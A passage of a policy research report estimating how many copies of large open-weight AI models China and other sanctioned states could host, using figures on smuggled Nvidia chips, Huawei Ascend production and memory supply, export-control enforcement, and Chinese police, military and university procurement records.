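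The table converts the estimates into copies of K3, assuming 32 H100s per copy, the number Hyperstack uses. This assumption is cautious because vessl needed only 16 H200s, which count as 16 H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Chips | Copies of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, low end, 2024 | 10,000 | 310 |
| CNAS, middle, 2024 | 140,000 | 4,400 |
| The Information's allegation about one network | 240,000 | 7,500 |
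| Epoch AI, low end, to the end of 2025 | 290,000 H100-equivalents | 9,100 |
| Epoch AI, middle | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 21,000 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 50,000 |

The uncertainty about how many chips are smuggled hardly affects the first of the four questions, whether a state can run one copy. CNAS's lowest estimate is enough chips to run 310 copies of K3, so China could host the model on smuggled chips alone even if the true number were 300 times smaller. If each copy generated tokens as fast as vessl's did for eight users, together they would generate over 7 billion tokens a day, or about ten million pages of text.

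Ten thousand chips would not sustain a frontier laboratory, which needs them for experiments and for serving customers as well as for the final training run. OpenAI expected to have more than a million accelerators running by the end of 2025. By the same calculation as for the rented chips, though, 10,000 H100s could train a single model of K3's size on 30 trillion tokens in a little over two months. Smuggled chips tend to arrive in separate lots for different buyers, which is a much bigger problem for training than for hosting because a training run needs all its chips together.

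The estimates do not measure how many smuggled chips the Chinese state can use. Most of the chips probably belong to companies that bought them for their own products. A city police bureau that wants 16 H200s still has to find a seller, but that should not be difficult in a market this large.

### What enforcement can achieve

BIS has a small budget and staff for this job. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and $235 million for 2026 to cover licensing and enforcement for every controlled product. Megaspeed's reported imports in November 2025 were worth more than three times the 2026 budget. BIS has fewer than 600 staff, and CNAS noted in 2025 that BIS had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia.

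An export-control violation carries up to 20 years in prison, a heavier penalty than the budget might suggest. The two departments report that fines across all export-control cases have risen eighteen-fold since the previous administration, but they don't give the amounts. The November 2026 rule's licence requirement for Southeast Asian buyers should also help.

Nvidia has developed software, Fleet Intelligence, that can help verify a chip's identity and location. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept it. A buyer who intends to move a server to China has a reason to refuse it.

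Supporters of enforcement can reasonably argue that it is useful even if it doesn't stop smuggling, because it makes the chips more expensive and slower to arrive. There is good evidence for the higher prices. In July 2025, Chinese buyers paid $490,000 for a server with eight B200s, about 50% more than the American price. But two months earlier the same servers had cost over 4 million yuan (about $560,000), so supply was probably growing faster than demand even though American agencies were investigating several of the smuggling networks.

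The evidence for delay is weaker. Resellers were offering B200s in China within months of the first large deliveries elsewhere. Delays may be more serious after the sale. Nvidia says it supports only authorised products, so the owner of a smuggled server has to find spare parts and repairs without Nvidia's help.

A higher price mainly deters large buyers. A laboratory that wants 100,000 B200s would pay about $2 billion extra at the July 2025 premium and would have to hide 12,500 servers from investigators. A ministry that wants to run one copy of K3 needs two servers and would pay about $330,000 extra.

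## Huawei Ascend: running the large open models on Chinese chips

A Chinese ministry that wants to host Kimi K3 can order Ascend accelerators from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, so it does not have to smuggle chips. Ascends are slower than Nvidia's best chips, and Huawei cannot make enough of them for the Chinese market. Slow arithmetic matters less for hosting a model than for training one, because a chip generating text spends most of its time reading memory.

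### The 910C, the 950PR and the 950DT

Huawei's main accelerator in 2025 was the 910C. The 950 series followed in 2026, with two versions that use the same processor but different memory. The 950PR has cheap, slow memory and suits processing prompts, which is limited by computing speed. The 950DT has high-bandwidth memory and suits training models and generating answers.

The Huawei figures in the table come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by one of the company's chairmen, and from the list of announced specifications in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. The figure for the 910C's memory comes from Tom's Hardware.

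| Chip | Memory | Memory speed | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910C | 128 GB | 3,200 GB/s | about 12,500 |
| Huawei 950PR | 128 GB | 1,600 GB/s | 8,000 |
| Huawei 950DT | 144 GB | 4,000 GB/s | 8,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s | 2,368 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 15,824 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 15,824 |

The 910C's TPP is an estimate. Xu said that 384 of the chips together perform 300 quadrillion operations a second, or about 780 trillion each, presumably at 16 bits.

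The 950DT has half the H100's arithmetic speed but 80% more memory, which it reads about 20% faster. It matches the H20's memory speed and has more than three times the H20's TPP. The H200 has about as much memory as the 950DT and is faster at both arithmetic and reading memory. The 950PR reads memory at less than half the H100's speed, so it is a poor chip for generating long answers.

The 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C. Epoch AI links this to its smaller dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If a wafer had one defect for every four square centimetres, 19% of the larger dies would work, compared with 37% of the smaller ones. But the 950 can calculate directly in 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, which the 910C cannot. One of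 these formats, MXFP4, has the same layout as K3's experts.

Published figures for the 950PR's memory differ. The Atlas 350, a card that Huawei builds around the chip, has 112 gigabytes and reads 1,400 gigabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware. For *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) tested a chip with the full 128 gigabytes. They explain that only a fraction of Huawei's dies and memory stacks meet the target, so the company sells the rest as lesser versions and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors.

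### How many Ascends one copy needs

The table shows how many chips are needed to hold the weights alone. The last column is for the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT that Epoch AI assumes Huawei is shipping in 2026.

| Model and size of weights | 910C or 950PR (128 GB) | 950DT (144 GB) | 950DT (96 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 1,561 GB | 13 | 11 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, 865 GB | 7 | 7 | 10 |
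| DeepSeek V4-Flash, 160 GB | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In practice K3 needs 16 Ascend chips, the same number as with H200s. Sixteen 950PRs have 2,048 gigabytes of memory. Setting aside 15% for working space and 1,561 gigabytes for the weights leaves 180 gigabytes for caches, about half as much as on 16 H200s. Sixteen of the larger 950DTs leave 397 gigabytes for caches. Sixteen Atlas 350 cards could hold the weights, but the fit would be very tight, with only 231 gigabytes left for working space and caches together. V4-Pro fits comfortably on eight of the larger 950DTs, with 114 gigabytes for caches, but eight 950PRs would leave only about 5 gigabytes.

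The 910C can store 4-bit weights but has to convert them to another format before calculating, which takes specially written routines. A host without those routines could store K3's experts at 8 bits. The file would then be about 2.8 terabytes and require 23 chips, or 28 to divide the experts evenly.

Memory speed limits 16 of the larger 950DTs to about 470 tokens a second when running K3 for one user. The limit is about 370 for 16 910Cs and 190 for 16 950PRs, compared with 560 for H200s. In vLLM's test, Nvidia's GB300s reached about an eighth of their limit. If 950PRs reached the same fraction, a single user would get over 20 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

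The 950DT has no official price, so Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 per chip. Sixteen chips would cost about $320,000, not counting servers and cables, which is about a third of what two smuggled B200 servers cost in July 2025.

### Linking hundreds of chips

Huawei compensates for having slower chips than Nvidia by connecting more of them. CloudMatrix 384 uses optical cables to join 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks, so that each chip can send 400 gigabytes a second to any other even when all of them are sending at once. Nvidia's comparable system links 72 chips in one rack. The Huawei system has well over one and a half times the arithmetic speed of 72 B200s and more than three times the memory. SemiAnalysis considers it more advanced than Nvidia's rack on some measures because of its networking, optics and software. According to Xu, Huawei had installed more than 300 of these systems by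 September 2025, which amounts to about 115,000 chips.

The links especially help mixture-of-experts models. Each chip holds 56 of K3's 896 experts in every layer when the model runs on 16 chips, and would hold seven on 128. When a token needs an expert on another chip, the system sends the token's data there and collects the result. Holding fewer experts leaves each chip more memory for caches, and with enough users, the chip can read those experts once and apply them to a large batch of tokens. This requires constant traffic between chips. Each message is small, so the delay in sending it matters more than the link's bandwidth.

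CloudMatrix also uses a lot of electricity. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* puts 42 of the systems at 23 megawatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A B200 uses 2.17 kilowatts including cooling, but performs nearly three times as many operations. Huawei's system therefore needs about 1.9 times as much electricity for the same arithmetic, and more if the 23 megawatts do not include cooling. The difference matters to a data-centre operator with tens of thousands of chips, but much less to a ministry with 16, which would need 23 kilowatts.

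The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 950DTs in 160 cabinets on 1,000 square metres of floor. *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (Li, 2026) reports that Huawei planned to first display it publicly at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. At 16 chips per copy, a full system could hold 512 copies of K3. Epoch AI doubts that so many chips can work as one machine, because Huawei can no longer give every pair of chips a connection free of other traffic. The full system has eight pods of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack, and data crossing between pods shares links with other traffic. This is a problem for training but not for hosting, since each copy can stay within one rack.

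Small hosts don't need a SuperPoD, since Huawei also sells the 950PR on cards.

### How well DeepSeek's models run on Ascends

The best-known throughput figures come from a June 2025 paper by Huawei and the Chinese start-up SiliconFlow on serving DeepSeek-R1, an earlier model with 671 billion parameters. They reported that each 910C in a CloudMatrix 384 generated 1,943 tokens a second when each user got at least 20. DeepSeek had reported about 1,850 per chip for its own service on Nvidia H800s, at a similar speed per user. The 910C's throughput fell to 538 tokens a second when each user got about 67. Huawei reached 1,943 by spreading the model's experts over 160 chips, so a ministry with 16 chips should expect less from each.

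Xu also said in his speech that the Atlas 950 would generate 19.6 million tokens a second, 26.5 times as many as its predecessor, and process 4.91 million a second in training, a 17-fold gain. Per chip, that is about 2,400 tokens a second for the 950DT and 1,900 for the 910C in generation, and about 600 and 750 in training. If he used the same models for both systems, the newer chip generates text about a quarter faster but trains about a fifth more slowly. That is consistent with a chip that has faster memory and less silicon, but these were forecasts made a year before the system was due.

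V4 ran on Ascends from the day of its release. According to Shan and colleagues, only Nvidia's and Huawei's software supported the model properly that day, and DeepSeek served part of its own traffic on Huawei chips from the start. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software had worked. Their analysis includes a detailed trace of V4-Flash running on 16 950DTs, credited jointly to SemiAnalysis and Huawei. The trace shows that the chips do much of the work in parallel. For example, they finish calculating the shared experts while the other experts are still running. This is good evidence that the software is well optimised, but the trace does not measure how many tokens the chips generate. Huawei publishes the time per step, and users have to work out the speed from the number of tokens per step that speculative decoding yields on their own texts.

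Shan and Patel tested a 950PR themselves in October. They timed how long each core waited for data from different parts of the memory, and the pattern confirmed that the chip has two dies. These tests don't show how fast the chip serves V4. In June SemiAnalysis announced a comparison of Huawei's chips with the H200 and B200 on the same test, which would be better evidence of throughput than anything from Huawei.

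On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950s, with measurements from two hours of its own service. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the average request had about 98,000 tokens of input, most of it already in the cache. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then got about 138 tokens a second. That is fast for each user, but the number of users per chip could be small. Faisal's *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (2026) adds that each card brought in about 118 yuan ($18) an hour. At that rate, a card running day and night would take in $20,000 in about seven weeks, which suggests that the chips do a worthwhile amount of work.

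The code is free for anyone to use, so a state with Ascend chips no longer has to write its own. In September, DeepSeek had also released Ascend versions of several of its programming libraries.

Some published throughput figures are calculated rather than measured. Tech Buzz China calculates that 16,000 Ascends could process 6.9 trillion tokens a day with V4-Pro, counting both prompts and answers. That rate is about 5,000 tokens a second per chip, nearly twice what a B200 managed in SemiAnalysis' document test. It is believable only if most of the input is cached or users accept slow answers.

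Analysts disagree about the quality of Huawei's software. Epoch AI thinks CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, is years behind and makes the chips hard to work with. Shan and Patel call the Huawei ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. They could both be right, since DeepSeek's engineers have put a lot of work into a few models. A host running one of those models benefits from that work but would have to do more of its own to run an unusual model.

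Other Chinese accelerators can also run V4. Several Chinese chipmakers, including Cambricon and Hygon, adapted their products to the model on the day it was released, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2026). Tom's Hardware noted that in spring 2026 the 950PR was still the only Chinese AI chip that could calculate in the 8-bit format FP8.

### Training on Ascends

Ascend chips have a weaker record for training models than for running them. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascends, and Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

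Reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascends are disputed, but a separate claim that a team further trained the finished model on them is better supported. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that the team had used a cluster of about 1,000 910Cs to further train all of V4's 1.6 trillion parameters, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. *SLAI T-Rex* probably describes this work. The claim is plausible because a thousand 910Cs have 128 terabytes of memory, about five times what the 16-byte rule requires for V4-Pro.

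Training the same model from scratch takes far longer. On 30 trillion tokens, with the chips at a third of their top speed, the Shenzhen cluster would need more than a year. Ten thousand chips could do it in about six weeks if they ran without serious failures, but Chinese hardware has had trouble with this. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reports that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded with inference but are struggling with training, which is much more complex. A state can adapt a downloaded model on Ascends whether or not anyone has trained a frontier model on them.

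### Where the dies and the memory come from

Much of the Ascend 910C is made outside China. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in Taiwan, in violation of US export controls, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Each 910C uses two dies, so these would be enough for about 1.45 million chips. Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out by mid-2026.

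SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has to replace it. The controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC can with the process it uses for Nvidia's newest chips. But Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculated that 20,000 a month would be ample for Huawei's needs.

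HBM supply is the tightest limit on Ascend production. Each 910C needs eight stacks, and until recently nearly all of them came from South Korea. The US announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024, but they took full effect only on the 31st. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, enough for more than 850,000 910Cs, which is slightly more than all the Ascends Huawei made in 2025. China's total stockpile was about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it up in 2026, after which the company will depend on smugglers and on Chinese memory makers, mainly CXMT, which has only begun to produce HBM in quantity.

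In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million. The stock of Korean HBM lasted longer than expected, and Huawei found a way to do without HBM in half of its chips:

| Chip, 2026 | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | ordinary low-power memory, probably from CXMT |
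| 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Huawei reportedly expects to ship the same total, 1.5 million chips. But Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, which would be only $8,000 per chip. Either most of the chips sell for far less than the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, or Huawei will deliver fewer than 1.5 million.

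The HBM shortage limits speed and training much more than it limits the number of model copies China can run. The 950PR uses no conventional HBM and has as much memory as the 910C. If all 750,000 950PRs have the full 128 gigabytes, they can hold about 47,000 copies of K3, more than twice as many as all the smuggled Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's middle estimate could hold. These copies will generate text slowly, but the 950PRs can also be used to process prompts while a smaller number of 950DTs generate the text.

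### Whether the shortage is growing

Chris McGuire, who criticized Nvidia's conduct in the Megaspeed case, argued in December 2025 that China was falling further behind. He estimated that Huawei would produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He expected Huawei to make more chips each year, but Nvidia's chips to increase faster in both number and speed.

Epoch AI reaches similar results. It converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 into 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million into 23 million, which puts Huawei's share at just under 4%. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1% as much as Nvidia in 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply that year, its share would reach only about 11%.

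Epoch AI's assumptions about CXMT imply that Huawei will get three to four times as much Chinese HBM in 2027 as in 2026, enough for roughly 850,000 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each. If Huawei also made as many 950PRs as in 2026, its total output would be about 800,000 H100-equivalents, slightly below this year's. This estimate is rough, and smuggled HBM or better yields could raise it. It suggests that the end of the Korean stockpile could offset a year of very fast growth at CXMT.

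The argument that Huawei is closing the gap with Nvidia rests partly on how quickly it is developing new chips. Huawei had planned to release the 950DT in the fourth quarter of 2026, then announced it for Huawei Cloud in August (TrendForce, 2026). The cloud service opened to Chinese customers on 30 September. That month Huawei also brought forward its next generation by several quarters and doubled the planned 4-bit speed of one version, the 960PR, from 4,000 trillion to 8,000 trillion operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026). Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. If the 960PR ships that year at the new speed, the ratio would be about nine at most, although the faster chip would not increase Huawei's supply of HBM.

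Estimates of Nvidia's lead over Huawei also depend on which memory is counted. Excluding stockpiled, smuggled and non-HBM memory, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's lead in computing power shrinks from about 200-fold in 2026 to 100-fold in 2028, as CXMT expands. Counting all the memory Huawei used in 2026, the lead that year is only 25-fold, but it grows once the stockpile is gone. China's domestic production is therefore catching up from a very low level while its total supply falls behind. In memory speed, which matters more for hosting, the lead falls from 71-fold to 32-fold when only Chinese HBM is counted.

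A Chinese agency that wants to host a model depends on how many Ascends exist and who gets them, while comparisons with Nvidia matter most to Chinese laboratories that want to compete with American ones. Huawei made about 500,000 Ascends in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025, by Patel and colleagues' figures, and most of them should still work. Supply was still so short in April 2026 that DeepSeek warned customers it expected V4's throughput to remain limited until the second half of the year, when systems with the 950PR would "ship at scale", according to Chow and Chen in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. By December, Ascend 950s were handling a substantial part of DeepSeek's traffic.

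### Whether other sanctioned states can get Ascends

So far Huawei has mainly offered foreign customers access to Ascend chips over the internet. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) describes a cluster of 950DTs for foreign customers that opened in November 2026 in a city on China's southern coast. The cluster cost 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million, which would buy at most 7,500 chips at $20,000 each. TechNode's *Huawei Clob brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 service to customers abroad on 30 November. *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026), in the Swiss trade magazine IT Reseller, attributes demand partly to geopolitics.

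A Russian or Iranian agency that rented such chips would avoid American suppliers, but Huawei or Beijing could cut off its access. To host a model itself, the agency needs the chips in its own country. Huawei has considered placing Ascends in Latin America, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). However, Chinese customers take most of the chips Huawei makes. China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design* cites a Reuters report that ByteDance alone has booked half of the Ascend 950 output.

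Scarcity can explain why Huawei does not export Ascends by the hundred thousand, but not why it would refuse to sell 16, about one in every 94,000 it makes in a year. Whether a friendly government gets enough to run one or two copies of K3 therefore depends on a political decision by Beijing and the legal risk to Huawei. In 2019 American prosecutors charged the company with deceiving banks about its business in Iran. Sales to North Korea would also break the UN ban on supplying it with electrical equipment.

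The United States has tried to discourage the use of Ascends worldwide. On 13 May 2025 BIS issued guidance stating that the 910B, 910C and 910D were probably made in violation of US export rules, because their design or production relied on American technology. Anyone who buys, sells, finances, services or uses these chips without BIS permission may be breaking US law. BIS first announced that using Ascends "anywhere in the world" was a violation, then removed those words. The guidance doesn't name the 950, which was not yet on sale, but BIS applied the same suspicion to any chip above the control thresholds from a company headquartered in China. The 950, with a TPP of 8,000, is well above them. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the guidance might be breaking Chinese law.

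The threat is most effective against companies and governments that have something to lose. Shortly after the guidance appeared, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascend servers, and her office soon withdrew the statement. A bank or cloud company that needs dollars or Nvidia chips has good reason to stay away from Ascends. An Iranian ministry already under American sanctions has little more to fear from BIS, so the guidance works mainly by deterring the shippers, banks and dealers it buys through.

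## China's police, military and local governments: hosting inside a country short of chips

China's technology companies buy accelerators by the tens of thousands and still run short. A police bureau or army laboratory that hosts its own model may need only one or two servers, so the national shortage might hardly affect it. Most of the evidence comes from procurement records. Chinese public bodies publish many of their tenders and contracts, and even the People's Liberation Army (PLA) runs a public procurement site.

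### Appliances with DeepSeek installed

DeepSeek released R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, in January 2025. Within weeks, Chinese companies were selling "all-in-one machines", servers with a DeepSeek model preinstalled. Architects' Tech Alliance's *DeepSeek Integrated Machines* lists 52 of them, priced from tens of thousands to millions of yuan (a dollar is about 7 yuan). Lenovo and the chipmaker MetaX had shipped over 1,000 of their machines, priced from 50,000 yuan, according to 环球网's *AI一体机市场“狂飙”,国产大模型落地引领市场新潮流*.

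Many of these machines run "distilled" versions of R1, which are much smaller Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Ctyun, the cloud business of the state-owned China Telecom, builds its appliances from servers with eight Ascend 910Bs, older Huawei chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. It offers one server, with 512 gigabytes in all, for distilled models of up to 70 billion parameters. The full R1 takes about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so it needs two.

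An appliance with Nvidia H20s cost 1.3 to 1.5 million yuan in early 2025, according to *The latest notes on DeepSeek's all-in-one machine* (Zhao, 2025), which is based on interviews with people in the trade. Eight H20s have 768 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the full R1 in one server. A Beijing start-up soon offered a machine that ran the full model for 149,000 yuan. It generated about 22 tokens a second when 金 (2025) tried it for the technology site QbitAI, which is fast enough for one official but probably not for a busy office.

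Government bodies were among the first customers. Zhuhai, a city in Guangdong province, put the full R1 on its government network in February 2025, according to SMM's *Zhuhai Launches DeepSeek Large Model for Government Affairs and Hotline Services* (2025). But Zhao found that demand for large installations had mostly ended by July. The remaining buyers were mainly universities, local companies and the governments of smaller cities. They typically had 200,000 to 400,000 yuan to spend on one or two machines, and asked for models of 70 billion parameters or fewer.

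High chip prices probably contributed to this. At the height of the boom, the H20's price rose by about 10% a week. But Zhao's interviewees mostly described buyers who doubted that the machines were worth the money. One dealer had sold 20 or 30 and knew of only one that was really being used, at a trading company with hundreds of shops. State-owned companies and government offices had often bought a machine just to have one, and even the leading manufacturers sold supporting software with only 10% to 20% of their machines. These accounts come from salespeople in the summer of 2025, and models have become far more useful since. Still, export controls can't easily explain why machines that customers had already bought went unused.

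The machines are also scattered across offices, which limits the models they can hold. A thousand of Ctyun's single-server appliances have 512 terabytes of memory in total, but if each is in a separate office, none can hold Kimi K3. Linked in groups of four in one data centre, they could hold 250 copies, if someone wrote the routines that the 910B needs for 4-bit weights. The two-server version is also short of memory for newer models. After the weights of DeepSeek V4-Pro and the usual working space, it has about 5 gigabytes left for caches. Its owner could install the smaller V4-Flash instead for free.

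Some local governments are now pooling their hardware. The information centre of the Guangxi region, 广西壮族自治区信息中心 (2026), budgeted 41.94 million yuan for a service to supply the regional government cloud with at least 354 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second. About 450 Ascend 910Cs would provide that, enough for 28 copies of K3. In Zhanjiang, a Chinese chipmaker is building a cluster from its own inference cards to run models such as DeepSeek for government offices, according to GMT8 Press' *YunTianLiFei won the bid for the Zhanjiang AI reasoning thousand calorie cluster* (2026) ("calorie" mistranslates the Chinese word for "card"). Shanghai's Minhang district budgeted 18.47 million yuan for a platform that manages different kinds of hardware together, according to 上海市闵行区大数据中心's *闵行区大模型应用能力支撑平台建设项目*. The police work largely on a separate network, so a pooled government cloud may not help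 them.

### What the police and the army order

The Jing'an branch of the Shanghai police signed a contract on 30 October 2025 for two Huawei servers with 16 Atlas 300V Pro cards (上海市公安局静安分局, *上海市政府采购框架协议采购合同*, 2025). Huawei designed the cards for analysing video, so they are poorly suited to hosting a large language model. They cost 14,796 yuan (about $2,100) each, and the whole order came to 791,328 yuan. A quarter of that paid for training, inspections and other services, including 12,000 yuan for the right to keep failed hard disks, presumably to protect the data.

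Other police bureaus are buying equipment specifically for large models. In June 2026, the Jinshan branch of the Shanghai police (上海市公安局金山分局) published a tender, *交通治堵大模型设备采购*, for a large-model system to manage traffic jams. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) describes police trials of DeepSeek for combining case files and analysing surveillance video. It also says officers mostly use the model to draft documents, but its source for this is a 2024 book, published before DeepSeek released R1.

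Far more is known about the army. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a specific accelerator. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Some of these requests were lawful at the time, because Washington did not restrict the A100 until 2022.

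In the largest contract, the National University of Defense Technology ordered a cluster of 474 servers for 396 million yuan, about $55 million. The servers cost about $116,000 each, well under half the price of eight H100s, so the cluster probably has fewer than the nearly 3,800 chips it would have with eight accelerators in every server.

Many of these chips are for work unrelated to language models. In January 2024 a cyber unit in Beijing sought four A100 servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026).

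A PLA laboratory's request from May 2025 is closer to self-hosting. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, found that the laboratory wanted 16 H100s to model infrared and electromagnetic signatures with DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. At 16 bits per parameter, the two models take up 204 gigabytes, which fits on three H100s. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than the 1,120 needed to fully fine-tune the larger model under the 16-byte rule, so the laboratory may have planned to retrain it. The same chips could have held the full R1, so a shortage of memory does not explain why the laboratory chose a 70-billion-parameter model.

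The PLA orders Chinese chips too. The Jamestown Foundation describes 100 Trust, a private company in Shanxi province whose AI hardware relies mainly on Huawei processors and Ascend accelerators. The company has won defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan. Ten million yuan would buy about 70 Ascends at $20,000 each, enough for four copies of K3, before the cost of servers. WireScreen found military units asking for Nvidia accelerators inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so orders for Chinese servers can include American chips.

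### What a tender proves

A tender shows that an agency wanted something and had a budget for it, an award shows that a supplier promised to deliver it, and a signed contract fixes the price. Only an acceptance record or a photograph of the machine would show that the chips arrived, and even then the agency might not be using them.

WireScreen's summary describes the PLA as acquiring the chips, and its analyst John Costello told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. The newspaper notes that the records do not document final delivery, and The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* is equally cautious about delivery. Still, it seems unlikely that suppliers failed to deliver in all of several hundred cases, since units kept placing orders for years.

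Counting the records gives a poor estimate of the PLA's chip stock. An agency that fails to find a supplier may publish the same request again, which inflates the count, and secret purchases do not appear. McFaul and Bresnick say their documents do not let them assess how many American chips the PLA uses. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), an earlier study, treats such requests as evidence of priorities and ambitions.

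Counts of tenders that mention DeepSeek also differ. In an October 2025 review, Reuters found about a dozen from PLA-linked bodies that year, according to Taiwan News, while the Jamestown Foundation counted dozens in six months. Both counts are tiny compared with the about 25,000 notices the PLA's site carries each day.

### The blacklisted universities

Universities on the US Entity List publish some of the most detailed records. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the list since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s through a little-known local company, according to the Reuters report *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026). The January 2026 licensing rule does not allow H200 sales to such a buyer. Baptista reviewed 26 procurement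 and corporate records from 2026. The table also uses a longer copy of the report, *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026).

| Buyer, 2026 | Chips | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical, October | 2 H200s | 874,700 yuan |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, January | two seven-month rentals of servers with 8 H200s | 882,700 yuan |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, April | computing services on at least 24 A100s | 375,000 yuan |
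| Beihang University, April | 4 A800s | 489,000 yuan |
| Shenzhen University, September | 3 H100s | 769,800 yuan |
| Wuhan University of Technology, June | server with an H100 | 355,000 yuan |

Beihang is also on the Entity List. On 19 November, CNN reported that at least six blacklisted universities had bought restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, two of them in the preceding few months, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). These procurement records are somewhat better evidence than a PLA tender, because many are awards or completed purchases and Chinese law requires the buyer to check that a supplier can fulfil the order. They contain little information about where the chips came from.

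Northwestern Polytechnical paid about $61,500 for each H200, roughly twice the usual price, but renting was much cheaper. If each of its January contracts covered one server, the university paid about 11 yuan ($1.50) per chip-hour for work that included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Hyperstack charges $2 an hour for an H100, and another Chinese supplier listed H800s at 10 yuan an hour. At 11 yuan, the 16 H200s needed for one copy of K3 would cost 1.5 million yuan a year, the price of a single H20 appliance in early 2025. These rental prices suggest there is no severe shortage, at least for customers who want a few servers and can send their data to a commercial data centre.

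The military also rents chips. Its Joint Logistics Support Force agreed to buy up to 20 million yuan of computing time from Paratera, according to WireScreen. At 10 yuan per chip-hour, the full amount would rent about 230 chips for a year. Because renting doesn't move chips across a border, American investigators have no shipment to stop.

### Who goes short

These quantities are all tiny compared with those of the large cloud companies. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, found that Chinese universities and research institutions obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Even if all 56 were H200s, they could run only three copies of K3. C4ADS considers its count almost certainly too low, partly because buyers often hide the chips in large orders for many products (C4ADS, *AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). But even a hundred times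 as many chips would be fewer than the about 10,000 H200s shipped to each of ByteDance and Tencent in 2026. ByteDance has also reportedly booked half the Ascend 950 output, which would be more than 500,000 chips at Epoch AI's estimate for the year.

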